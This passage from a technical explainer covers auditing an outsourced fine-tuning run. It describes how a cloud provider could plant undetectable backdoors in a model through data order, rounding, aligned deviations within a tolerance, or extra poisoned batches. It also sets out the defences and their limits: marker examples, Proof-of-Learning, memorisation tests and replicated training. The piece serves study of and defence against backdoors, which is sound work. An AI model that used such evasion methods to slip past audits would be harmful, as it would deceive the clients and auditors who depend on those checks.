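Naming a public pseudorandom generator in the specification also helps. The theorem lets the provider pick the random numbers directly. With a public generator, the provider can pick only the seed, and would have to try seeds until the output happened to contain a usable pattern, which is presumably hopeless for this backdoor. The provider might still gain something by choosing among seeds, because the seed also fixes the data order, and Shumailov and colleagues needed to control only the data order to plant their backdoors. The provider loses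 that choice if both sides commit to their parts of the seed in advance.

### How far the theorems reach

The start-up's model gets its weights from gradient descent rather than directly from a random generator, so it is not a random Fourier feature network. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights would survive gradient descent. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a later extension to arbitrary networks and language models, but the extension requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that constructions for the networks people use today tend to show only that a backdoor escaped selected defences, which is much weaker than a proof that it is undetectable.

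The Fourier-feature backdoor, though undetectable, may give its owner no special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than those produced with the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction avoids this problem and works for deep networks, where it changes only the randomness of the first layer. For any input, someone with the key can find a different input that gives almost the same output, and nobody can find such pairs efficiently without the key. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage in telling the backdoored model from an honest one. In a small experiment on a single layer with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, the key produced two inputs whose outputs were about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ apart.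 Without the key, the best of three search methods found a pair whose outputs were 0.13 apart. However, the guarantee against unlimited testers no longer holds for a backdoor this strong, and they only conjecture that efficient tests would still fail.

These networks must have a first layer of random weights that compresses the input and stays frozen during training, and their later layers must not stretch or shrink distances much. Llama-70b has no such first layer. So nobody has proved that a practical construction could hide a backdoor in a model like the start-up's from every efficient white-box test. But there is also no proof that any scanner catches every backdoor in such a model.

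### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The client may be able to get rid of a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered running the model on several randomly noised copies of each input and averaging the answers. This removes the effect of small triggers, but the client has to know roughly how small they are, and too much noise ruins the model's normal answers.

A client could also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further. However, "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network as a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, so a backdoor in it would survive any amount of fine-tuning. A client who trained for hours without any weight moving would still have good reason to be suspicious.

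For some tasks, a later defence works even against undetectable backdoors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. The user repeats this with fresh values of $u$ and takes the most common answer. The program never has to add $x$ and $y$ directly, so a wrong answer prepared for that pair does little harm.

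The method transfers to machine learning when the correct answers have a suitable structure, for example when they are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. It needs no assumptions about the model, so it works even if the provider has tampered with the model in arbitrary ways. Averaging over nearby inputs lacks this protection, because an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs for all inputs near a chosen one. But good explanations of long division are not close to a polynomial of the student's question in any useful sense. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for real-world models.

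### Marker examples that the client plants

The client can also plant its own backdoor to check the provider's training. In *vTune*, a method by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, the client adds marker examples to its dataset, typically 0.5% of the total. Each marker is an ordinary example with a trigger phrase at the end of the question and an unlikely phrase, the signature, at the start of the answer. After training, the client sends the model about ten of the marked questions and checks whether the signature appears in the answers. This needs no access to the weights, so it also works for closed models.

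The statistical test compares the result with what a provider could achieve by guessing. Its null hypothesis is that the model always returns the most probable signature, given everything about how the client generated it except the signature itself. Let $p$ be the chance that this guess is right, $N$ the number of markers and $r$ the share that must respond. Then

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) \le \sum_{k \ge rN} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

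Suppose $p$ is one in a billion and at least 5 of 50 markers must respond. The formula gives about $2 \times 10^{-39}$, and Zhang and colleagues report values around $10^{-40}$. But the formula treats the markers as independent guesses, although they all share one signature. A provider that guessed the signature would pass on every marker, so the safer figure in this example is one in a billion, which is still more than enough to reject guessing.

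Honest training passed easily. On seven datasets, 61–100% of the markers worked in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 36–100% in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Every marker worked in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Zhang and colleagues conclude that OpenAI performs the service as stated, but their test can't show this because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, vTune doesn't check the number of epochs or the fine-tuning method.

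The marker test may not even catch a provider that skips half of the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if 50 of 10,000 examples are markers and half of the markers must respond, a provider would have to train on about 35% of the data for a 1% chance of passing. This assumes that a marker works only if the provider trained on that example. But the markers share a trigger and a signature, and in another of their experiments five markers were enough to make the backdoor work every time. If the start-up's dataset contains 500 markers, a provider that trains for one epoch on half of the data still trains on about 250 of them. One epoch was enough to embed the markers reliably on four of the seven datasets, so this provider could well pass.

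A provider that could pick out the markers might train on those alone. GPT-4o did not find them in any of the full-sized datasets. Searching for repeated phrases sometimes worked better. On two of five datasets, searching for the most common ten-word phrases found part of the signature after covering only 0.5% of the examples. Zhang and colleagues consider this unreliable because the provider doesn't know which phrase length to search for, but trying several lengths takes little compute compared with training a model.

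Extra data don't affect the test. If the provider trains for three full epochs on everything the start-up sent, including the markers, and mixes in 250 examples of its own, the markers all work and the result looks as convincing as after an honest run. The null hypothesis is only that the provider never trained on the markers, so rejecting it doesn't show what else the provider put into the batches.

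## What a dishonest provider could hide inside numerical differences

An auditor has to repeat at least part of the run to find out what went into the batches. On different hardware, the auditor must tolerate some numerical difference, which a dishonest provider can exploit. How much the provider can hide depends on what the auditor compares. If the auditor compares only the final weights, honest differences may be so large that a completely different run would pass. If the auditor checks each step and allows a small deviation, the provider can make small changes in one direction that add up. Even a provider that follows the recipe exactly can repeat the work and deliver whichever result it prefers.

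### Comparing only the final weights

Suppose the auditor repeats all 3,000 steps and measures how far its final model is from the provider's. The largest difference it accepts as honest, its tolerance, must be at least as large as the usual difference between two honest runs. In the image-classifier runs of Summers and Dinneen, models whose starting weights differed by one bit gave different predictions almost as often as models with different seeds. With a tolerance wide enough for such runs, the auditor would also accept a run with another seed or data order, and probably one that skipped part of the data, so the provider could do any of these and attribute the difference to the GPU.

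Fine-tuning may leave less room to hide changes. Srivastava and colleagues measured a distance of 1.1 for a different GPU type and 133.2 for a different data order, so a tolerance of 3 would catch a run with the wrong order. It wouldn't necessarily catch a backdoor, because the distance measures how far the weights have moved, not how the model behaves. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers to give different answers for a chosen image on different GPUs, while deliberately keeping the new weights close to the originals. Two networks can also behave identically when their weights are far apart, because renumbering a network's hidden units rearranges its weights without changing what it computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compared networks after matching up their units.

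Jia and colleagues split the training run into short sub-runs because honest runs from a shared checkpoint differ less over a short stretch. A server that secretly adds a backdoor has to train the model on two tasks at once, and the resulting update is easier to distinguish from honest updates before those have diverged much from each other.

### Small deviations in the same direction

Suppose the auditor checks every training step. It loads the provider's weights, repeats the step, and accepts the provider's result if the deviation is within a fixed tolerance. The next check starts from the weights the provider reported, which include the deviation the auditor just accepted, so the auditor never measures the total deviation across steps.

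Let $e_i$ be the deviation at step $i$. If the deviations are honest rounding errors of size 1, independent of each other and equally likely to point either way, their products cancel on average, and after $N$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \Big\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\|e_i\|^2 = N$$

Over $N$ steps, honest errors therefore add up to about $\sqrt{N}$, or about 100 for 10,000 steps. A provider that makes every deviation point the same way reaches a total of 10,000, although each step looks no worse than an honest one. For the start-up's 3,000 steps, the totals are about 55 and 3,000.

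The provider doesn't need to use the whole tolerance to cause more drift than honest errors would. Adding a push of 0.1 in the same direction at every step shifts the result by 1,000 over 10,000 steps, ten times the total from honest errors. A push of 0.01 would match the honest total. An auditor also has to set the tolerance above the typical honest error to avoid failing many honest steps. If the auditor allows five times the typical error, the largest possible drift rises to 50,000.

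These totals understate the provider's advantage, because honest errors mostly point in directions that don't matter to the provider. If the errors were spread evenly over 70 billion weights, 10,000 of them would move the model in any direction chosen beforehand by only about 0.0004 times the size of one error. Real rounding errors are surely less evenly spread, but a provider that deliberately introduces errors can put the whole deviation in the direction it wants.

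The experiments of Srivastava and colleagues give a rough sense of scale. Their dataset and batch sizes imply about 2,150 training steps for the language model and about 78,000 for the image classifier. If the distance of 1.1 between GPU types came from independent errors over a full run, the same errors all pointing one way would have moved the language model by about 50 or the classifier by about 310. A different data order moved the weights by 133. If errors neither grow nor fade during training, deviations no larger than honest ones at each step could perhaps move a model about as far as a change in the training recipe does.

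They usually do one or the other. If the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ from the earlier formula, by which each step multiplies an existing difference, stayed at a constant value $a$, the totals after $N$ steps would be

$$\text{honest: } \sqrt{\frac{1 - a^{2N}}{1 - a^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{aligned: } \frac{1 - a^N}{1 - a}$$

For 10,000 steps with deviations of size 1, this gives:

| Factor per step | Honest errors | Aligned deviations | Ratio |
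|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 1,000 | 45 |
| 1 (no growth or fading) | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1.001 | 490,000 | 22 million | 45 |

With a factor of 0.99, training undoes about 95% of any push within 300 steps, so the provider would do better to push near the end. With a factor above 1, a tiny push can grow enormously, but so do honest errors, and the formula stops being accurate long before it reaches the distances in the last row. The provider would also have to predict where an early push will end up, which seems very hard early in a run from random weights, where Kwok and colleagues found training to be chaotic.

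The factor differs for each direction in weight space, so it matters which direction a backdoor needs. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so the loss on them may hardly change when the model learns to respond to it. The factor would then be close to 1, and the simple sum would be a fair guide. This is plausible but only a guess, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened their backdoors.

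### Longer stretches or shorter ones

The same arithmetic suggests that the auditor should compare longer stretches of training. Over a stretch of $L$ steps, independent honest errors add up to about $\sqrt{L}$, so that is roughly the tolerance the auditor needs. There are $N/L$ stretches, and the provider can use the full tolerance in each, which gives a total drift of

$$\frac{N}{L} \cdot \sqrt{L} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{L}}$$

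Checking 10,000 steps one at a time allows a total drift of 10,000. Checking them in stretches of 100 allows 1,000, and checking the whole run with one comparison allows 100.

This seems to contradict Jia and colleagues' choice of short sub-runs. The formula holds only if honest errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. If they grow much faster, as they apparently did for Summers and Dinneen, a long stretch needs such a wide tolerance that the provider gains more than it loses. The best length therefore depends on how quickly honest runs of this model diverge, which the start-up's auditor would have to measure.

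### Choosing among honest runs

An honest training run can pass any numerical check. A provider can exploit this by training the start-up's model several times, changing only what the specification leaves open, such as the order of additions, and delivering the version it prefers. The figures in this part of the argument come from simple assumptions, not published experiments.

If a share $p$ of honest runs has some property, the chance that at least one of $K$ runs has it is

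$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If a property turns up in one honest run out of 100, a provider that tries 100 runs has about a 63% chance of getting it. One such property might be a tutor's tendency to recommend one publisher's textbooks slightly more often than usual. The provider would have to pay for 300,000 training steps to make those 100 attempts. Getting a model that gives a chosen answer to a chosen secret phrase is much harder. If that happened by luck in one honest run out of a billion, the provider would need about a billion runs.

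For the same amount of computing, a provider gains far more by choosing between results at every step than by choosing between complete runs. Suppose it computes each step twice, with the additions in a different order, and keeps the result that lies further in the direction it wants. If the errors in that direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the better of two results is on average 0.56 above the mean. Over 10,000 steps, the provider gains about 5,600. If it instead trained two complete models and kept the better one, it would gain about 56, because the total error of a complete run has a standard deviation of about 100. Both strategies take 20,000 steps of computing.

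However, the gain of 5,600 applies only to the part of each error that lies in the direction the provider wants, and in a large model that part is tiny. If an error of length 1 is spread evenly over 70 billion weights, about 1/265,000 of it lies along any given direction, so the gain shrinks to about 0.02. A provider that could pick the better rounding for every weight separately might get back to 5,600 at best. Actual hardware falls between these cases, because a GPU that divides up a matrix multiplication differently changes many sums at once. Choosing among honest results therefore gives a provider less influence than pushing freely within a tolerance, possibly much less.

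Srivastava and colleagues discuss this kind of choice in their scheme, where a dishonest provider might manipulate its log of rounding decisions. They argue that the provider could select among models that differ only in rounding but couldn't embed a specific backdoor, because all of those models come from the agreed data and settings. They also argue that a client who would accept any random data order has little to fear from rounding, which changes the weights much less. But a dishonest provider would choose its rounding deliberately, and a carefully chosen small change can matter more than a large random one. Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

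### Choosing the seed or the data order

A provider that may choose the data order has the same kind of freedom, with much bigger effects. The number of possible orderings of the start-up's 100,000 examples has 456,574 digits. Such a provider can look at the current weights before each step and pick the next batch accordingly.

A public generator with an open seed gives the provider much less freedom to choose the order. A 64-bit seed still allows about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible orders, but the provider has to fix the seed before the run starts. To judge a seed, it has to train until it can tell how the model will turn out, which is close to doing a complete run for each seed it tries. If the start-up picks the seed, the provider can't choose the order at all.

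Shumailov and colleagues cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 90% to between 26% and 31% by rearranging which examples went into which batch. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered its accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points and made almost no difference to a small text classifier. Their backdoor attack also repeated some genuine examples and left out others, so it changed more than the order. It succeeded 91% of the time with one trigger, but another that changed the image by the same amount worked only 34% of the time, against 11% without an attack. Most of the models had learned the backdoor after three to five manipulated batches, so someone who checks only a few training steps could miss the attack.

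A dishonest provider can't pass off a different batch as a rounding error, because rounding doesn't affect whether batch 1,412 contains example 88,301. An auditor with the seed and the dataset can recompute the list of batches without training anything and check for an exact match, so this is the least expensive part of the problem for the start-up to solve. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from.

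### What researchers have shown so far

No one appears to have published a demonstration of planting a chosen backdoor during training through rounding or the order of additions alone. Several results come close, but each leaves out some part of that attack.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, tested whether the order of additions could change a trained classifier's answer when the weights and input stayed exactly the same. A graph neural network that sorts scientific papers by topic got 405 of 500 right on average, and 402 in the worst orders their search found. The effect was larger on inputs altered to mislead the model. They conclude that standard tests can overstate a model's robustness to such inputs by up to 4.6%, although the largest loss in the detailed results for this network is 19 answers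 out of 500, or 3.8 percentage points.

The worst-case figures assume that every order of additions is possible, and a real GPU may never produce most of them. In a simpler test on a linear classifier, 1,000 actual runs varied about a third as much as the full set of orders that Shanmugavelu and colleagues constructed. But they found that other work running on the same GPU could change the order enough to cause some of the errors at least 75% of the time, which matters for cloud customers who share hardware. Only inputs close to a boundary between two answers were vulnerable, and when the researchers moved the linear classifier's inputs far enough away, no order of additions changed the answer. The experiments don't show that a provider could use such small effects to steer thousands of training steps.

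Möller and colleagues built backdoors that are activated by numerical differences. They tested three image classifiers on five NVIDIA GPU configurations. For almost all pairs of GPUs, at least 94% of their attempts produced a model that classified a chosen image differently on each GPU, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. One part of the method selects among versions of the model that differ only in rounding, which makes it the most similar published method to choosing among honest results. However, the method also changes the weights in ways that no honest run would. It worked less well when it targeted several images at once.

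*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a four-billion-parameter language model, using a backdoor that doesn't depend on any particular input. Given identical requests, the altered model was about three times as likely to write insecure code on the target platform as on another, while its scores on two standard benchmarks stayed similar. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a related backdoor that activates only when someone compiles the finished model (translates it into a faster form for particular hardware).

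For the start-up, these results are mainly another reason not to rely on tests of the finished model, since a tutor that behaves well on the auditor's GPU may behave differently on the GPU that serves students. They don't show that a provider can hide planting a backdoor from someone who repeats the training, because the training that made these models sensitive to hardware departed from any honest recipe, and a sufficiently strict replay should expose that.

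*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that interferes with training itself without touching the data. It targets asynchronous training, in which several threads update one shared model without waiting for each other, so some updates rely on outdated weights. By controlling only when the threads ran, the researchers made an image classifier give one chosen label up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 10% normally. The attack was designed to work even when secure hardware protects the program and the training data. But it delayed whole updates, a far larger intervention than reordering additions, and produced a general bias with no secret trigger. A specification that requires synchronous training rules this attack out.

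Tiny numerical errors have caused security failures in other fields. *GPM* (2025), a paper on backdoors in differential privacy, recounts one example. Differential privacy adds random noise to an answer so that nobody can infer much about any single person in the data. In one common method, floating-point rounding made the last digits of the noisy answer depend heavily on the true answer, which leaked much more about it than the mathematical guarantee allowed. Planting a backdoor in a training run is presumably harder, because the provider has to use the last digits to write a new behaviour into the model, while the attacker in this example only has to read information from them.

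The start-up should therefore treat tampering with the data, the order or the weights as proven threats, and tampering through rounding alone as a possible one. The fact that nobody has demonstrated a rounding attack is only weak reassurance, because a provider that nobody checks has much easier ways to plant a backdoor. Providers could have a reason to try rounding once auditors check every step within a tolerance. Researchers could test this on a small model by measuring how large honest deviations are, then seeing whether deviations of that size, all in a harmful direction, are enough to teach it a trigger. If they are, a tolerance that never rejects an honest provider could still be too wide to keep out a backdoor.

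## Checking a run within a tolerance

To check the start-up's run within a tolerance, someone has to decide what the provider saves during training, which part the auditor repeats, and how far apart the two results may be. Of the four methods, only replicated training, which repeats stretches of the run at rival clouds, was designed for a client like the start-up. The others are for an owner who wants to prove they trained a model, a regulator who wants to know what data went into one, or a user who wants to know that a provider ran the right model. These different purposes affect which kinds of cheating each method catches.

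### Replaying the largest updates

Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning so that the owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it, and so that a company could check work it had outsourced to other machines. During training, the provider saves the weights every $k$ steps. For every step, it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the hyperparameters. It then encrypts this record for the auditor, signs it, and publishes it with a time stamp, so the provider can't alter the record later.

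The auditor first checks the starting weights. If the provider claims they were random, the auditor tests whether each layer's weights look like draws from the agreed distribution. A small image classifier failed this test after about seven training steps, so a provider can't easily pass off a trained model as a fresh one. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own record. The start-up can skip this part because both sides know the public base model and can compare hashes.

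Next, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and picks the $Q$ largest moves in each epoch. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the $k$ recorded steps, and compares its own result $W'_{t+k}$ with the provider's $W_{t+k}$. The reproduction error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) = d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k})$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, such as the straight-line distance. The auditor accepts the record if no error exceeds the tolerance $\delta$, which has to satisfy

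$$\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

The reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ is how far apart two models end up when two parties train them independently, with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batches. The lower limit protects honest providers, and the upper limit stops someone from passing off an unrelated model.

Jia and colleagues measured these errors on a 20-layer image classifier trained for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. The table gives the largest honest error as a fraction of $d_{\text{ref}}$.

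| What the auditor repeated | Straight-line distance | Largest change in a single weight |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.769 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic settings | 0.569 | 0.307 |

An honest repeat of the whole run ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would have, so there is almost no room to set a tolerance. When the auditor repeated single steps, the honest error was about a thousandth of the reference distance. The deterministic settings helped less than the bit-identical runs that *FoldAttention* reports would suggest. They didn't help at all with a deeper classifier, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the settings missed its main source of randomness.

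Saving a checkpoint once per epoch, as many developers do anyway, already kept the error well below the reference distance. For the start-up, suppose the provider saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and the auditor replays the largest move in each of the three epochs. The auditor then repeats 300 of the 3,000 steps. The provider stores 30 checkpoints, which take about 25 terabytes at 840 gigabytes each. With $S$ steps per epoch and $E$ epochs, the auditor can expect to need this share of the dataset:

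$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E} = 1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

The steps that change the weights most are a good place to look for a forged record. Jia and colleagues tested a record spliced from two unrelated runs. At the join, the weights jumped by about the full reference distance, far more than in any honest step. An auditor who replays the largest step of every epoch, 200 steps in all, would find that jump, while one who replays 200 random steps would find it in about one of every 390 audits.

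A provider who wants a backdoor has no reason to make such a jump. It can do all the training it promised and add a little poisoned data to some batches, and the weights will move by roughly the usual amount. An auditor who replays the largest moves could easily find them all honest and never check the poisoned batches. Jia and colleagues also concede that someone who knows $Q$ can make sure the honest steps are the largest, and they suggest replaying some random steps as well.

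### Why nobody can prove that a tolerance is safe

Proof-of-Learning leaves a wide range between the honest error and the reference distance. Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the average size of a few training updates. This tolerance is very loose if the auditor checks one step at a time. A provider that did nothing in a step would be off by exactly the size of the update it skipped, so it would pass whenever that update was smaller than average.

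Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, asked whether a better choice exists. Several of them had also worked on the original method. They consider a single training step, whose honest result varies slightly because of the hardware. Let $g$ be the honest update and $\bar{g}$ its average. An auditor with tolerance $\delta$ accepts a share

$$\Pr\left(\|g - \bar{g}\| \le \delta\right)$$

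of honest updates. Fang and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on the noise, that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts any required share, say 99.9%. They also prove that if forged updates follow some fixed distribution, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the first number is larger than the second, no tolerance can do both jobs.

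These proofs don't give the auditor a way to find either number. The smallest tolerance for a step depends on the exact distribution of the noise at that step, which changes with the hardware, the software, the current weights and the training settings. Proof-of-Learning assumes the noise is the same at every step, and Fang and colleagues show that a constant tolerance can be too loose. The largest tolerance is even harder to find, because it depends on what the forger does, and the forger can adapt to any tolerance the auditor announces.

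The auditor could instead set the tolerance by measuring honest errors on several machines and adding a margin. But when many steps are checked, the tolerance must allow for rare, large errors. If the start-up's auditor checked all 3,000 steps and each honest step independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, an honest run would pass only about 5% of the time. For 99% of honest runs to pass, each step would need about a 99.9997% chance of passing. The auditor would need very many measurements to learn how large the error gets in the worst three steps out of a million.

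Fang and colleagues suggest scaling the tolerance to the update:

$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \cdot \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

Here $g$ is the provider's update and $g'$ the auditor's. The rule limits how much they can differ in direction as well as in size. With $\alpha = 1$, it stopped every forgery they knew of, but it is still loose for the start-up's purposes. The vectors $g$, $g'$ and $g - g'$ form a triangle in which $g - g'$ is the shortest side, so the angle between the two updates can be almost 60 degrees. A provider could add a vector nearly as long as the honest update. The rule is tight enough to expose a provider that skipped the training, but it leaves plenty of room for one that trained properly and also worked on a backdoor.

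Proof-of-Learning also checks only some of the updates. This is safe if, whenever any update in the run is invalid, at least one of the checked updates is invalid too. Fang and colleagues say that nobody knows how to choose such a subset, and that looking at the size of each update separately is not enough. If only one step was tampered with, it is hard to see how checking fewer than all the updates could reliably catch it. Every replay starts from the provider's own checkpoint, so if the provider tampers with step 40, step 41 will still pass.

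Fang and colleagues also produced forged records that passed Proof-of-Learning's published checks, for a fraction of what earlier forgeries cost.

### Testing whether the model remembers its data

Choi and colleagues instead ask whether the provider trained on the data it reported. They consider a company that reports its training data to a regulator and might lie. The company hands over the dataset, code, hyperparameters and checkpoints. The auditor then uses a series of low-compute tests to choose which parts of the run to replay.

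The first safeguard is the seed. The provider computes it from the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1, \ldots, d_a$ are the training examples, $H$ is a hash function, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the provider may choose so that it can repeat an experiment with a new seed. The seed determines any random starting weights and the order of the data. Deriving the order from the seed guards against examples designed for a particular moment in the run.

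The start-up supplies its own data, so its provider has less opportunity to design examples. But the formula still lets the provider choose among about four billion data orders. The start-up can prevent that by choosing $s_{\text{rand}}$ itself.

An agreed order is useful only if the provider follows it. Choi and colleagues found a way to check this without repeating any training. Just after a model has trained on an example, it does unusually well on that example, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

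$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\left[L(d', W)\right] - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of held-out examples that the model never trains on. A high value means that checkpoint $W$ predicts example $d$ better than it predicts unseen examples. The held-out set consists of the last examples in the seeded order, so the provider can't pick them to suit itself.

Researchers trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, for 18,000 steps on web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each stretch of data was highest in the checkpoint saved directly after the model trained on it. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of open language models. It was clear in the one-billion-parameter version and weaker in the smallest version, especially near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

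The auditor can turn this pattern into a statistical test of the data order. It takes some examples that the provider says the model saw in a given stretch and counts how many show a bigger jump in memorisation than the median training example. If the provider had used a random order, each example would have an even chance of exceeding the median, and the chance of at least 70 out of 100 doing so would be about 0.00004.

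A similar comparison shows roughly how much data the provider may have skipped. The auditor finds a level below which the jumps of, say, 10% of the held-out examples fall. Few of the examples the model trained on should fall below that level, while skipped examples should behave like held-out ones. This gives a limit:

$$\text{share skipped} \le \frac{\text{share of the stretch's examples below the level}}{\text{share of held-out examples below the level}}$$

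If 3% of the examples in a stretch fall below the level, the provider skipped at most about 30% of the examples in that stretch. Choi and colleagues simulated providers that skipped 0, 5, 50 or 95% of a stretch. An auditor who looked at only 1% of the data could tell honest stretches from ones with even small omissions. This bound assumes that the provider skips examples at random, so a provider that skipped the ones most similar to the rest might be harder to catch.

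These tests take little compute because they calculate losses without updating the model, which takes about a third as much work as training on the same example. The auditor needs four sets of losses, each on 1% of the data, so the tests use $4 \times 1\% / 3$, or about 1.3%, of the original training compute. Replaying suspicious stretches of the run takes more. To judge those replays, Choi and colleagues divide the reproduction error by the average distance that the provider's and the auditor's weights moved. This avoids a single fixed tolerance for the whole run, but the auditor still has to choose a limit for the ratio.

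The start-up could use these tests to catch a provider that trains for one epoch instead of three. Most of the experiments trained a model from scratch for a single epoch, although one GPT-2 run over two epochs showed the same effect. Choi and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so someone would have to check that a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples shows the same pattern of memorization and forgetting.

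Extra data are a much bigger problem. Like the start-up's marker examples, the memorisation tests don't reveal what a provider adds, because the auditor can't test for an example it has never seen. Choi and colleagues looked for such additions in how far the weights moved. Adding 50% more web text to one stretch of training produced a visible spike, and so did adding computer code equal to 5% of the stretch, since code is quite unlike web text. But that 5% is about 0.3% of the whole run, and Souly and colleagues needed a far smaller share to plant a backdoor in a language model trained from scratch.

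Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. They add that a provider could hide larger changes by temporarily lowering the learning rate. The method is therefore a good way for the start-up to check whether the provider did the work, but it can't reliably show whether the provider did anything else.

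### Repeating stretches at rival clouds

The start-up could also avoid setting a tolerance in advance by having several clouds repeat the same stretch of training. Comparing their results shows how much honest runs differ and makes an unusual result stand out. Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), which Jia and colleagues presented in their 2025 paper on outsourced training, uses this idea.

The client picks one provider to do the entire run in stretches of $k$ steps and downloads the weights after each stretch. For $m$ of these stretches, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers. With $n$ providers in total, it gets $n$ versions of each of these results and measures the distance between every pair.

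The method relies on honest results lying close together. The client must assume that at least a share $r$ of the providers is honest. It looks for the group of distances that vary least among themselves, choosing as many distances as there should be honest pairs. With 16 providers, half of them honest, that means 28 of the 120 distances. The client then tests whether enough of the main provider's distances to the others fit this group. If not, it concludes that the main provider cheated.

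RTTD usually compares models' behaviour instead of their weights. It uses a measure called Zest, which hides parts of some reference images, records how each model's answers change, and summarises the pattern in a list of numbers. Jia and colleagues chose Zest over a weight comparison because a cheating provider who knew the method could keep its backdoored weights close to a clean model's. Their simulated attackers failed to imitate clean behaviour closely enough, even when they knew the reference images.

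In the main experiment, eight of the 16 providers were honest and eight inserted different kinds of backdoors into small image classifiers. Each stretch lasted about five epochs and came halfway through training. RTTD identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. Each simulated provider used its own random seed, so the honest providers' results differed more from one another than they would in the start-up's case, where everyone would use the same seed. Jia and colleagues also report successful tests on text backdoors and with as few as three providers.

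This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the malicious providers do not collude and do not use the same backdoor with the same settings. If the eight malicious providers in the experiment had all inserted one backdoor in the same way, their results would have been as close together as the honest ones. The client would have seen two tight groups of eight and could not have told from the distances which group was honest. With nine such providers and eight honest ones, the larger group would have been the malicious one.

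Competing cloud companies seem unlikely to plan this together, but they could produce matching results without coordinating. If they all used the same compromised training library, it might insert the same backdoor everywhere. Some apparently separate providers might also rent their machines from the same company. A more ordinary worry is that two lazy providers could easily choose the same shortcut, such as a lower-precision number format, because it is the cheapest. The assumption that providers will deviate in distinct ways is therefore much more natural for backdoors than for cost-cutting.

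A second provider could also warn the main one that the client was checking a particular stretch, if the two colluded. The client can guard against this by waiting for the main provider's result before sending the stretch to anyone else, so that any warning comes too late.

Comparing behaviour has a more basic problem. Zest would measure no difference between an ordinary classifier and one with the black-box undetectable backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. Jia and colleagues' reasoning that every backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour may still hold for the backdoors they tested. Comparing the weights and architecture might reveal a difference that Zest misses, so a careful client would use both kinds of distance, and only a backdoored model that was close in both would pass.

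As for the cost, suppose the start-up uses three providers and repeats three stretches of 100 steps each. The two additional providers do

$$m \cdot k \cdot (n-1) = 3 \cdot 100 \cdot 2 = 600$$

extra steps, a fifth of the original run. If the main provider tampers with a single step, the chance that the client repeats the stretch containing it is $m \cdot k / T$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. Here that is 300 out of 3,000, or 10%. To cover every step, the start-up would have to pay for the training three times and show its dataset to three companies. A provider that needs to tamper with many steps is easier to catch, and Jia and colleagues expect that further clean training would often weaken a backdoor planted in just one.

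### A separate tolerance for every operation

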